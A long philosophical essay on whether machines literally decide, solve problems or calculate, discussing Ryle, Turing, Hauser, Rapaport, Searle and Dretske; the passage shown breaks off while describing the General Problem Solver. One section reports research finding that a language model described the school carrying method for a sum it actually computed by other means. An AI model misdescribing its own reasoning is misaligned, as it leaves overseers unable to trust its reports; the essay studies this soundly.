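# Whether machines literally make decisions and solve problems

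## What it means to say a machine does the same task

Textbooks, engineers and governments commonly define artificial intelligence (AI) by the human activities it automates. Bellman gave an early definition of this kind in *An introduction to artificial intelligence* (1978). Russell and Norvig quote it in *Introduction* (2010), the opening chapter of a standard AI textbook, as the automation of "activities that we associate with human thinking", such as decision-making, problem solving and learning. The chapter prints "the automation of" in square brackets, so Russell and Norvig probably added those words. *Decision-Making and Problem-Solving Methods in Automation Technology*, a report by Hankins, Pennington and Barker from NASA's Langley Research Center, described the aim of automation as machines with "more decision-making and problem-solving capability", above all in tasks for which nobody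 had explicitly programmed them.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system", and say that a system that produces them automates processes "traditionally handled by human judgement".

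All these authors name the machine's task with a psychological verb, such as decide, solve, choose or calculate, or with a noun made from one. People ordinarily use these verbs for what a being with a mind does. But "the automation of decision-making" can mean either building something that makes decisions or building something that spares people from making them. When a town replaces a traffic policeman with a light on a timer, it automates the job of deciding who goes next, but few people would insist that the timer decides.

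In the Commission's example of hiring software, selecting a candidate counts as a recommendation if people evaluate the output, and as a decision if the output takes effect automatically. The software itself can be the same in both cases. This usage makes sense for a regulator, who cares about what happens to the candidate, but it doesn't establish whether the software decides in the sense that a recruiter does.

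Some definitions of AI avoid the difficulty through their wording. Russell and Norvig quote Ray Kurzweil's phrase about machines that perform "functions that require intelligence when performed by people", and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky used similar definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that such definitions "duck the question" of whether an action that indicates intelligence in a person also indicates it in a machine. By contrast, the philosopher John Haugeland described the goal of AI as "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Russell and Norvig list Bellman's definition next to Haugeland's, under the heading "Thinking Humanly", though Bellman's words also fit the weaker reading.

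The dispute is over whether psychological verbs such as "decide" and "solve" can be literally true of machines, in the same sense as they are of people. The alternative is that a machine runs an automated analogue, a process that substitutes for the psychological activity without being an instance of it.

### Four senses of "the same task"

In the weakest sense, a machine does the same task as a person if it produces the same result. Suppose one person washes the dinner plates by hand and a neighbour uses a dishwasher. Both end up with clean plates, which is what they wanted. This sense of "same task" sets no condition on how the plates became clean, or on what would have happened with other plates.

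Performing the same function is a stricter requirement. For every input in a stated range, the machine has to give the output that a competent person would give. Whether it does depends heavily on the range. A good dishwasher meets the requirement for ordinary crockery, but fails if the range includes a cast-iron pan, because it strips off the pan's seasoning, whereas a competent person would keep the pan away from hot detergent.

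A machine follows the same procedure as a person if it takes the same steps. A person washing a plate scrapes it, scrubs it, looks at it and scrubs again where it is still greasy, while a dishwasher sprays it with hot water and detergent from rotating arms. The two procedures match when described coarsely (wet the plate, loosen the dirt, rinse) but not when described in detail. A claim that two procedures are the same or different therefore needs a level of description and a reason for choosing it. Some dishwashers use a sensor to measure how cloudy the water is and lengthen the cycle if necessary, which brings their steps somewhat closer to the person's.

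Finally, in the strongest sense, the machine might perform the same activity, doing the work with whatever understanding, aims and accountability a person brings to it. A person washing dishes knows what plates are for, wants them clean, and may have promised a flatmate to do them. If a fork is still greasy, the flatmate can fairly complain to that person, whereas a dishwasher's owner can complain only to the manufacturer or whoever loaded it.

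These senses do not nest neatly inside one another. Someone who washes up badly has performed the activity and missed the result.

The distinctions between the four senses matter little for washing dishes. "The machine washes the dishes" is literally true because, in English, a thing washes dishes if it gets them clean with water, even if it has no aims or understanding. "Decide" may require more. The sense that is enough to make a psychological verb true of a machine may differ between verbs such as "calculate" and "decide", so each verb has to be considered separately.

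One view is that whether a machine does the same task is only a matter of words. *Philosophical Foundations* (Russell and Norvig, 2003), a chapter from an earlier edition of their textbook, compares "Can machines think?" with "Can machines fly?" and "Can machines swim?" Most people agree that aeroplanes fly but that submarines do not swim, because the English word "swim" implies moving parts of one's body. The Russian equivalent applies to ships. The answers to the questions about flying and swimming do not affect an engineer's work.

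The comparison seems right but limited. English speakers have settled what swimming requires, and submarines do not do it, but nobody has settled what deciding requires. It might require weighing reasons, wanting something or being answerable for the outcome, and a machine may have one of these and lack another. Saying that a machine "decides" also has consequences that saying a submarine "swims" does not. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, moral and legal standing in European and other traditions depends on inward states of mind as well as outward deeds.

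### Solving and trying to solve

Part of the disagreement arises because the verbs are of different kinds. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) distinguishes task verbs, which report what someone is doing, from achievement verbs, which report that someone has succeeded. Its pairs include treating and healing, hunting and finding, and travelling and arriving. Someone who uses an achievement verb asserts that some state of affairs holds in addition to the activity. For example, a doctor cures a patient only if the doctor treats the patient and the patient is well again.

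Verbs for tasks and verbs for achievements take different adverbs. A person can aim at a target in vain but not hit it in vain, and a doctor can treat a patient assiduously but not cure one assiduously. Ryle put "solve" among the achievement verbs, along with "prove", "discover" and "detect", and held that adverbs such as "carefully" and "attentively" do not properly qualify any of them. A person can, however, carefully try to solve a problem. Ryle also observed that people often use the achievement verb for the task, as when a doctor boasts of curing a patient who later fails to recover.

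Success can also come by luck, as in Ryle's example of a random jolt that repairs a clock. If "solve" works in the same way, an automatic process solves a problem whenever it produces a correct solution, whether or not anyone tried. English partly supports this. People say that a new bypass solved a town's traffic problem without crediting the bypass with thought, but they would not say that it solved an equation. When "solve" means finding an answer, and not just removing a trouble, it seems to imply a solver who was in some way dealing with the question. Ryle warned that verbs such as "deduce" resemble "score" and "unlock" in some respects but not all.

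Ryle did not list "decide" among the achievement verbs in this discussion, and it fails his test for them because people can decide carefully, hastily or reluctantly. The verb also does not require success, since someone who decides badly has still decided. A correct solution might be enough to make "the machine solved it" true, but no correct outcome could by itself make "the machine decided" true. Anyone who claims that machines literally decide therefore has to point to something in the process.

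Ryle's account of doing something with one's mind on it suggests what an automatic process would need to satisfy a task verb such as "try to solve". On his account, a person does a task this way by being ready for other demands of the same kind, and no hidden inner effort is required. A careful driver, for example, need not have thought of the donkey that may bolt out of a side street, but must be ready for it. This condition looks much like performing the same function, and a machine with a wide enough range of suitable responses might meet it. Ryle's further condition is harder for a machine to meet. We expect people who apply their minds to a task to be able to tell, without research, what they have been engaged in. The passage concerns people, though, and it would be a stretch to claim Ryle for either side of the argument about machines.

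### Literal, technical and metaphorical uses

Programmers say that a computer decides whether two strings of text match. The program compares the first characters, then the second, and so on. It returns "no" at the first difference, and "yes" if both strings end together without one. In the theory of computation, a procedure decides a yes-or-no question if it stops and gives the correct answer for every permitted input. By that definition, the computer does decide whether the strings match. The statement is true because "decide" has a technical meaning here, which requires only the same function.

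In a metaphor, by contrast, the words keep their ordinary meaning, but the speaker does not mean the sentence literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Searle's remark that water flowing downhill "tries to get to the bottom of the hill". The word "tries" has its ordinary meaning here, although no one believes that water tries to do anything.

Drawing an ordinary conclusion from a technical premise can lead to error. The argument from "the program decides" and "whoever decides has weighed the options" to "the program has weighed the options" works only if "decides" has the same meaning in both premises. Official language makes this mistake easy to make. The European Commission cites a technical standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", with a note that in AI a premise may be a feature or raw data.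 The note extends "reasoning" to much that logicians would not have recognised as such. The Commission puts "learn" and "reason" in quotation marks in some sentences but drops the marks around "learn" in others, and it uses none when it explains that decisions are conclusions or choices made by a system.

### Functionalism and meaning

The case for literal use usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what the system is made of. The belief that it is raining, for instance, is whatever state rain typically causes and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads its owner to take an umbrella. Russell and Norvig explain that, on this view, two systems have the same mental states if their causal processes are isomorphic, meaning that they correspond part for part. If deciding is a causal role of this sort, a machine with a state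 that fills the role literally decides. On Searle's rival view, biological naturalism, mental states depend on causal powers of neurons, which a program with the same structure may lack. Russell and Norvig object, fairly, that the theory does not explain which powers these are.

A thought experiment associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec supports functionalism. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with electronic devices that have exactly the same inputs and outputs, and that the person's behaviour stays the same throughout. Moravec is convinced that consciousness would remain, while Searle is equally convinced that it would fade away. Russell and Norvig argue that the electronic brain would still say it feels fine when asked, and that only functional properties, which the original brain shared, can explain that answer. They conclude that either consciousness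 is still present or, if Searle is right that it fades, it never had any effect on what the person did.

The argument may have false implications. The philosopher Patricia Churchland noted that it also applies to larger pieces of the brain, and even to a whole brain replaced by a lookup table, a vast list that pairs every input with its output. Many people cannot accept that a list has experiences, and it is no easier to accept that one deliberates, or weighs options and reasons before settling what to do. The table computes the same function as the brain by a wholly different procedure. Functionalists can exclude it because they care about the causes between input and output, but they then have to specify which causes count. Russell and Norvig concede that their statement of the theory leaves "isomorphic" undefined. Until someone defines the term for deciding, functionalism shows that a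 machine could decide but not which machines do.

A machine might have the right causal organisation and still lack something, because its states might mean nothing to it. The bit pattern 1010110 stands for the letter V under one convention and the number 86 under another, and the circuit is in the same state either way. This meaning is derived, because it comes from users and designers. A state has original meaning if it means something to the system itself, as a person's belief about rain is about rain whether or not anybody interprets it. A machine with only derived meaning has no thoughts about rain, so if deciding to take an umbrella involves such a thought, the machine does not make that decision and its users only interpret it as doing so.

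Even simple devices make the boundary hard to draw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example, after McCarthy, of a room thermostat with dry ice held next to its sensor. The thermostat will "take" the room to be colder than it is and mistakenly turn on the furnace. Those who see the beginnings of original meaning here can point out that the sensor's state guides the device's behaviour without an interpreter, and that this state can be wrong. Their opponents reply that it is wrong only by the standard of the people who wanted a warm room, since the thermostat has no stake in the temperature. The reply seems strong for thermostats, but that does not make it equally strong for every machine.

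### Turing's replacement for the question

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, to avoid arguing about the word "think". In the original version, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

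Turing had a serious argument for setting aside the question of whether machines think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that nobody has direct evidence of other people's inner states either. He wrote that we ordinarily have "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. Many researchers have been content with this answer. Russell and Norvig report that most of their colleagues do not care whether people call a working program real or simulated intelligence.

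But replacing a question does not answer it, whether or not any program passes the test. Passing a test of conversation may be good evidence of thought, but it does not settle what thought is or whether some other process could produce the same replies. Failing it shows little, since a machine might be intelligent but unable to pass for a person. The test also has no bearing on calculators or chess programs, which people say calculate or choose even though they cannot hold a conversation.

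Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in a way this has come true, because even people who deny that machines think still say that computers try to initialise their printers and search for devices. Usage may have changed because speakers noticed that machines do what these verbs always meant, or because speakers widened the verbs' meanings to include machines. If they widened the meaning of "decide", then "the machine decided" is now true, and anyone who wants to know whether the machine weighed or wanted anything has to ask that directly.

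Philosophers and engineers have given four main answers to the question that Turing set aside. The first is that a machine with the right causal organisation decides and solves problems as literally as a person does. The second is that saying a machine decides or solves problems is only a manner of speaking, useful for predicting what the machine will do but not true in the sense in which it is true of people. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known account of why this way of speaking is useful. The third is that such statements are true of machines in a thinner sense. For example, a machine can count as having solved a problem because it found the solution, even if it never tried to. The fourth is that the answer depends on what each verb requires and what each machine has, so a machine might literally calculate but never literally decide.

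## Whether a pocket calculator adds

Most people who own a pocket calculator would say that it adds, and few would say that it thinks. The philosopher Larry Hauser argued that these opinions conflict. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, print his argument alongside comments by the computer scientist William Rapaport and Hauser's answer to them, all of which the two men first presented in 1991. Hauser named his calculator Cal and reasoned as follows:

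1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

"Calculating" here means doing arithmetic, and by "thinking" Hauser means having at least one mental property, such as seeing, wanting, believing or calculating. The first premise is that whatever calculates thinks, which allows for things that think but can't calculate. On Hauser's view, his cat thinks because she knows where her food bowl is, though she can't subtract. The conclusion is therefore only that Cal has a single mental ability, and it doesn't follow that Cal is a self or is conscious.

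The argument works only if "calculates" means the same in both premises. The first premise seems obvious when one imagines a person working out a sum, and the second when one looks at a calculator's display. If the calculator lacks something essential to what the person does, "calculates" changes meaning between the premises. Hauser considers four things the calculator might lack: consciousness, autonomy, meaning, and a range of other mental abilities. He tests each as a requirement for calculating, applying it to people as well as to Cal, and rejects any requirement that would imply that people don't calculate or make it impossible to tell whether they do.

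### Consciousness, autonomy and other abilities

One objection is that calculators have no conscious experience, so Cal does not really calculate. Hauser replies, much as Turing replied to Jefferson, that if consciousness were the test, we ought to doubt whether our neighbours calculate, and we don't. This shows that we don't use consciousness to judge whether something calculates, but it leaves open whether calculating requires consciousness. A jeweller can likewise recognise gold by its colour and weight without showing that those properties are what make it gold. Still, anyone who raises the objection needs a reason to think that arithmetic requires consciousness, and Rapaport, who otherwise disagrees with much of Hauser's argument, thinks it probably does not.

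Another objection is that calculators only do what people tell them to. Rapaport answers that people's physical makeup also limits what they can do, and that calculators can do things their makers never mention. On many models, entering a number, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing "=" repeatedly gives successive powers of the number (3, then 9, then 27), although the manual often omits this.

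The history of computing gives a better reason to dismiss this objection. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living. Turing described such a person as following fixed rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail" (quoted in Lupacchini 2026, *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*). These people calculated, so calculating can't require much autonomy. The same argument would not work for deciding, because someone with no authority to deviate from a rule seems to have little left to decide.

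Cal can do only arithmetic, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that it calculates. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, that runs a program with exactly the same procedures as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things. Anyone who thinks otherwise would have to explain which other abilities calculating requires, and why. Hauser quotes a remark by the philosopher Fred Dretske, generally an opponent of his, that we don't deny that people can love just because they can't do differential calculus.

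### Rapaport's reply that mere calculating is not thinking

Rapaport is sure that Cal calculates, but he objects to the first premise. In what he calls the minimal sense, thinking means exercising at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in this sense, which Rapaport finds unsurprising. In the maximal sense, thinking means having all or most mental abilities, roughly what a machine would need to pass Turing's test. Doing arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. To come closer to maximal thinking, Cal would need a fuller theory of arithmetic and the ability to set its own problems and interpret its own answers. Rapaport concludes that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end of a spectrum and calculators near the other.

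Hauser answers that a difference of degree is not a difference of meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He also points out that a test as demanding as Turing's would exclude cats and chimpanzees. Hauser's argument seems stronger, since Rapaport's spectrum fits badly with his own claim that "thinking" has two senses. But both find it almost incredible that anyone would deny the second premise, so we learn little from their exchange about whether Cal adds in the sense that a person does.

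Rapaport's own series of ever smaller calculators makes that premise less obvious. Cal Jr. can only add, and MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. MicroCal, an example he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece of paper with the whole equation on it. Rapaport is tempted to draw the line between physical devices that execute a program and static texts, but he says the line would be hard to place exactly.

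The cardboard performs the same function as a competent person if the range contains only one sum. A calculator that accepts whole numbers of up to eight digits has to handle 10<sup>16</sup> pairs of them, far too many for its maker to have listed the answers, so it needs a general procedure. This seems to be largely why people readily say that calculators add but hesitate over the cardboard. If so, whether a device adds depends on what it would have shown if someone had pressed other keys, as well as on the answer it shows on one occasion.

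### Whether the numerals mean anything to the machine

Dretske and Searle both deny the premise that Hauser and Rapaport share. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguishes what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument itself does. He argues that a computer does not even do arithmetic. It manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, and symbols carry information in the true sense only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them. In the terms introduced earlier, the calculator's numerals have only derived meaning, and adding requires original meaning.

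In an earlier paper, "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske argued that a machine's symbols lack a connection to the things they are supposed to stand for. As Hauser explains the view, a person's word "dog" signifies dogs because the sight and sound of dogs can prompt the person to use it. A computer may store the information that dogs are animals, but no dog has ever affected the symbol it uses for them. Other people can observe this difference, unlike a difference in consciousness.

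Hauser has two replies. The first is that the causal links that meaning requires may be quite indirect, since people who are blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour, and Helen Keller's books were not meaningless to her. The second is that nobody can see or hear numbers, and they do not cause anything, so Dretske could require at most that a thing be able to apply numerals to items in the world, as people do when they count. Hauser thinks Cal would pass if it could count key presses or the repetitions of a loop in its program.

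Rapaport corrects him here, since a pocket calculator can't count its own key presses, and suggests instead that Cal links the numerals on its keys and display to numbers, in the form of internal data structures. But he notes that those structures are arguably numerals too. If so, Cal links one kind of numeral to another, as Dretske said.

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion by another route. His best-known remark on the subject, which Floyd (2012) dates to 1947 in *Turing and Wittgenstein*, is that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". The remark is about a mathematical paper that Turing published in the 1930s, though it can look like a denial that machines calculate. In that paper, Turing asked what a person can work out with a pencil, paper and fixed rules. He assumed that such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols and be in only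 finitely many relevant states of mind. A Turing machine is an abstract description of a worker with those limits. Lupacchini reports that the logician Robin Gandy emphasised that Turing's analysis made no reference to calculating machines. Floyd argues that Wittgenstein and Turing were mainly concerned with the foundations of mathematics and logic, not the philosophy of mind. The remark therefore concerns the origins of the theory of computation, and is weak evidence for either side about pocket calculators.

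Elsewhere Wittgenstein asked, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He commented that mathematical signs must also be used outside mathematics, or "employed in mufti" (civilian dress). In Lupacchini's account of this view, a sign has meaning through its use, and "2" means something because people also count chairs with it. Someone who only manipulated numerals by rule, and never counted or measured anything, would be playing a game with signs. A pocket calculator does the same, although its owner also uses numbers to count and measure things.

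Awkwardly, this argument also applies to a turnstile whose display advances by one for each person who passes through. The turnstile can only add one, but it would have a better claim to be adding than Cal, because its numerals have the link to the world that Cal's lack. A defender of Dretske could reply that the count still has no relevance for the turnstile, since the turnstile is no better or worse off if the count is wrong. That seems true, but it makes adding require something close to having interests. It is not clear that a person needs an interest in the outcome to add up a column of figures, although they may need one to bother doing so.

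### What an adding circuit settles by itself

Searle's argument about the circuit is easier to follow with a small example. *Pondering computation in the real world*, a forum post, describes a half adder, a circuit with two switches and two lights that adds two binary digits. The "sum" light comes on if exactly one switch is on, and the "carry" light comes on if both are. If "on" stands for 1 and "off" for 0, the lights show the answer in binary, with the carry digit first. When both switches are on, only the carry light comes on, which gives 10, or two in binary. To add longer numbers, engineers chain slightly larger circuits that also accept a carry from the previous column. The procedure resembles the column addition children learn at school, but in base two.

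However, nothing in the circuit makes "on" stand for 1. The table shows the result if "on" stands for 0 and "off" stands for 1, for both the switches and the lights.

| Switches | Carry light, sum light | Reading with on = 1 | Reading with on = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
| off, on | off, on | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| on, off | off, on | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
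| on, on | on, off | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

The circuit computes the sum of the two digits on the first reading and that sum plus one on the second, though it physically does the same thing in both cases. An engineer who examined the wiring without knowing the convention could not tell which function it was "really" computing.

Searle (2002) generalises the point in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address he gave about a decade after his 1980 paper on the Chinese Room. He asks how a computer multiplies six by eight. One might answer that it adds six repeatedly, that it does the addition by converting the numerals to binary, and that at the lowest level it only writes and erases zeros and ones. Many theorists concede that the multiplication depends on the observer but hold that the zeros and ones are really there. Searle replies that people assign the zeros and ones too.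 He argues that whether something computes is relative to an observer, just as something is a chair only because people use it or regard it as one. He contrasts this with a heart, which pumps blood whatever anyone thinks.

Searle contrasts the machine with a person doing the same calculation. The person consciously follows the rules, and this explains what they write down. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", he says, but behaves as if it were because somebody designed it to.

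Searle also makes the more extreme claim that, on the standard textbook definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, asks why, in that case, people seldom think of describing stomachs, hurricanes or rocks as computing. One reason is that a calculator would have given a different answer if someone had pressed different keys, whereas a matching pattern in a wall only records what its molecules happened to do. Searle accepts that a stricter definition, requiring causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He thinks his main point would survive, and the half adder suggests that he is right, because it has the required causal relations and they still fit two functions.

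The psychiatrist Awais Aftab holds the opposite view, that a calculator embodies a relationship between mathematical entities regardless of its place in human lives. In reply, the philosophy of psychology blog post *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* describes a device that shows "3" when someone presses "1", "+", "2" and "=". The post suggests that the device might instead have added 2 and 4 to get 6, with each numeral standing for twice its usual number, and that its workings don't show which sum it did.

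Once the calculator can multiply, its numerals can no longer be read as each standing for double their usual value, because "two times three is six" would then mean that four times six is twelve. The more operations a calculator has, the fewer ways there are to read it as doing ordinary arithmetic. Aftab is therefore right that something about the machine is independent of us, since most objects have no structure that fits arithmetic at all. But someone could still reinterpret the operation keys along with the numerals, and only the users' conventions rule that out.

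Searle's argument does not show that "the calculator adds" is false. "This is a chair" is literally true, even though being a chair depends on there being people who sit. Similarly, a calculator might literally add because people made it for finding sums, read its display in a settled way and can rely on the answers. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, a report of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, describes a position of this kind, that something is a computer if people decide they can use it as one. However, "adds" would then have a weaker sense than it has for a person, since a woman adding up a bill in her head is adding whether or not anybody uses her for it.

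### Calculators as a replacement for adding

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who also object to applying psychological verbs to parts of people such as brains, deny that a calculator calculates at all. According to *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?*, they hold that "the computer calculates" means only that the computer goes through the processes needed "to produce the results of a calculation without any calculation". This seems doubtful as an account of what shoppers mean when they say that a calculator adds, since few of them intend to say that no calculation took place. It is more plausible as a claim about what calculators actually do, but that claim needs an argument.

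Preston (2012), in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, classes computers as "replacing-technologies", machines that produce the result of a human activity without the activity taking place. He considers it an accident that we took the word "computer" from the people who computed and gave it to the machines. If we had called the machines "EDMs", for "electronic digital machines", he argues, we would naturally describe them as the devices that human computers use.

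One of Preston's reasons is that anything a computer does breaks down into purely mechanical steps, such as reading or erasing a symbol. A complex human action also has simpler parts, but the person means to do these too. Adding a column of figures, for instance, includes adding the units and writing down the carry. Functionalists will object that a person's adding also depends on neurons firing, which nobody means to do. Preston could answer that a neuron's firing is not a small action that the person performs. But a functionalist can then say the same of a transistor's switching, that it happens inside the calculator and is not a small action the calculator performs.

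His other reason seems stronger. Psychological verbs come in groups, and when we seriously apply one of them to someone, others could apply too. We say that computers search or wait, but we have no use for saying that they hope, regret or reconsider. This at least partly answers Hauser's question of why other abilities should matter. Someone adding up a bill can lose her place, suspect a mistake, check the total or notice that it is absurd for two coffees. It is reasonable to think that being able to do such things is part of what we mean by saying she is adding, and a pocket calculator can do none of them.

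Dishwashers, one of Preston's examples of devices that people describe in human terms, pose a difficulty for this argument. A dishwasher spares its owner washing up, and it also washes the dishes. A device can therefore replace someone's activity and still do the same thing, if the verb refers only to the result or the function. Preston needs "add" to require more than "wash" does, and English seems to allow both uses. "Add" requires little in "the calculator added the figures", but a teacher who asks whether a child can add yet wants to know more than whether the child can press the keys. Rapaport describes a person who never learned arithmetic but has instructions for using a calculator. He says this person would be adding by pressing the buttons, and could still truthfully say, "I don't know how to add."

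### How users repair the answer

Even the claim that a calculator performs the same function as a person depends on what people do with its output. Collins argues in *Artificial Experts* that machines have many of their abilities only because of how we embed them in society. They can mimic us partly because we help them or overlook their mistakes.

Suppose a woman is 69 inches tall and wants her height in centimetres. She multiplies 69 by 2.54 on her calculator, which shows 175.26, and tells people she is 175 centimetres tall. She knows, probably without thinking about it, that the 69 was correct only to the nearest inch, so her real height is somewhere between 173.99 and 176.53 centimetres and the extra 0.26 means nothing. Similarly, a calculator that keeps eight digits and drops the rest will show 0.9999999 if someone divides 1 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 3. Most users will read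 this as 1.

In both cases people usually credit the calculator with the whole task, although the user did part of it. A designer could add a rounding rule, but the right amount of rounding depends on what the number is for. Describing a missing person requires less precision than tailoring, and the intended use can't be determined from the figure 69 alone.

This is a good reason to doubt that a calculator converts heights as a competent person does, but a weaker reason to doubt that it multiplies. A pupil who answered 175.26 in an arithmetic test would get full marks, and a pupil who answered 175 might lose a mark. So whether the machine matches the person depends on whether we compare them on pairs of numbers or on practical questions. The rounding error with 1 and 3 is different, because there the machine's arithmetic is wrong and the user corrects it.

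### Simulated fires and simulated sums

People who doubt that machines think often point out that a simulation of something is not the thing itself. Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood. In his later address, he added that a weather program does not explain how a hurricane works. He made the same point about word processors, which do not explain how typewriters work even though they simulate typewriters better than any AI program he knew of simulated the brain.

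But some simulations produce real results. A simulated fire burns nothing, whereas a letter typed on a word processor is a real letter. Likewise, if a program simulates a clerk adding 36 and 59, and the simulated clerk writes down 95, the program has produced the correct sum. Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds, which are imitations, from synthetic diamonds, which are artificial but real. Dennett similarly observed that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, but that vodka is real vodka whoever makes it. Sums are like vodka in this respect, because their origin doesn't affect whether they are correct.

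That settles the status of the answer, but not whether the machine that produced it was adding. The philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a property depends only on causal organisation, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. If it does, a simulation that reproduces the pattern also has the property. Burning fails this test because it depends on particular chemical reactions, and a computer can reproduce the pattern of a fire without getting hot.

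Adding is a harder case. A marble machine and an electronic circuit can perform the same additions, so the material does not seem to matter. But the half adder had the same causal organisation under both readings of its lights, and only one reading made it an adder. "Adds" therefore meets the criterion only if the pattern includes more than the circuit, perhaps the keys, the display and the people who use them. And if adding requires understanding what numbers are, the criterion cannot be applied until it is known whether understanding depends only on causal organisation, which functionalists and Searle dispute. The comparison with fire therefore gives little support to either side.

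### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A pocket calculator's procedure at least resembles the school method, but some machines get the right sum quite differently. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how one of its language models (neural networks trained to predict text) computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit.

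The last digits, 6 and 9, make 15, so the answer must end in 5. If the estimate places the answer in the nineties, the only possibility is 95. Neither path has to produce the whole answer, and the estimate can be off by several units without changing the result. A child using the school method would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. For this sum, both methods compute the same function by different procedures, at least when described in this much detail. Described more coarsely, the procedures have something in common, because both treat the last digit separately and then settle the tens.

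The difference in procedure does not seem a good reason to deny that the model adds. Hauser argued that a machine need not calculate the way people usually do, as long as a person could follow its procedure and would be calculating in doing so. Someone could work out 36 + 59 by judging that the sum is ninety-something and ends in 5, and we would say that this person had added the numbers. Hauser's condition still leaves Dretske's question open, since the person in the example knows what the numerals stand for.

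When asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from text about arithmetic, and although the explanation describes well how people add, it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the network. The working that a language model writes out before an answer also may or may not reflect how it got there. People misdescribe their own methods too, but someone who had just combined an estimate with a last digit could normally say so when asked. This is close to Ryle's condition that people who apply their minds to a task can tell, without research, what they have been doing. Researchers had to study the network's internal workings to find out how the model had added.

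## Whether the General Problem Solver solved problems

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology asked college students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic. They used the students' descriptions to design the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to behave as much like the students as possible. An early account, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), dates from the end of December. The three men presented GPS in Paris the following June, and the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed their paper.

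According to the Paris paper, a problem exists when a problem solver "desires some outcome or state of affairs" without immediately knowing how to attain it. Adding up a restaurant bill isn't a problem in this sense for most adults, because they know what to do at every step, and a calculator always has a next step too. GPS, however, had no method that was sure to succeed. It had to search, and it could follow a series of steps that led nowhere. This makes it a better candidate than a calculator for literally solving problems. But the definition also requires a desire, and it is much less clear that GPS had one.

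### How the program worked

GPS works on problems that someone can state in terms of objects and operators. An operator changes one object into another, as a saw changes logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. Whoever sets up the problem also supplies a list of possible differences between objects, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty.

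The program's main method is means-ends analysis. In the example used to introduce it, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The school is some distance away, and his car could reduce that distance, but the car won't work. It needs a new battery. A repair shop could install one, but the people there don't know he needs it, so he looks for a telephone.

GPS follows this pattern with three types of goal. To transform one object into another, it compares them, picks the highest-ranked difference and sets up a goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it finds a relevant operator in the table and sets up a goal of applying it. If the operator doesn't fit the object, the program sets up a further goal of transforming the object into one that fits, and the cycle starts again one level down. A "goal" here is a record in the computer's memory that gives the type of goal and the objects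 it concerns. Before working on a goal, the program checks whether it seems worthwhile. For example, it rejects a subgoal if the difference to remove is no easier than the original one.

The Tower of Hanoi fits this format well. Psychologists have long used this puzzle to study problem solving, and researchers now also give it to language models. The three-disc version has three pegs, A, B and C, and starts with all the discs on peg A, with the largest (disc 3) at the bottom and the smallest (disc 1) at the top. The solver must move the whole tower to peg C, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, uses this version to explain what Newell and Simon called a problem space, which consists of all the possible states and the operators that lead from one to another. This puzzle has 27 states, since each disc can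 be on any of three pegs and the discs on a peg can lie in only one order.

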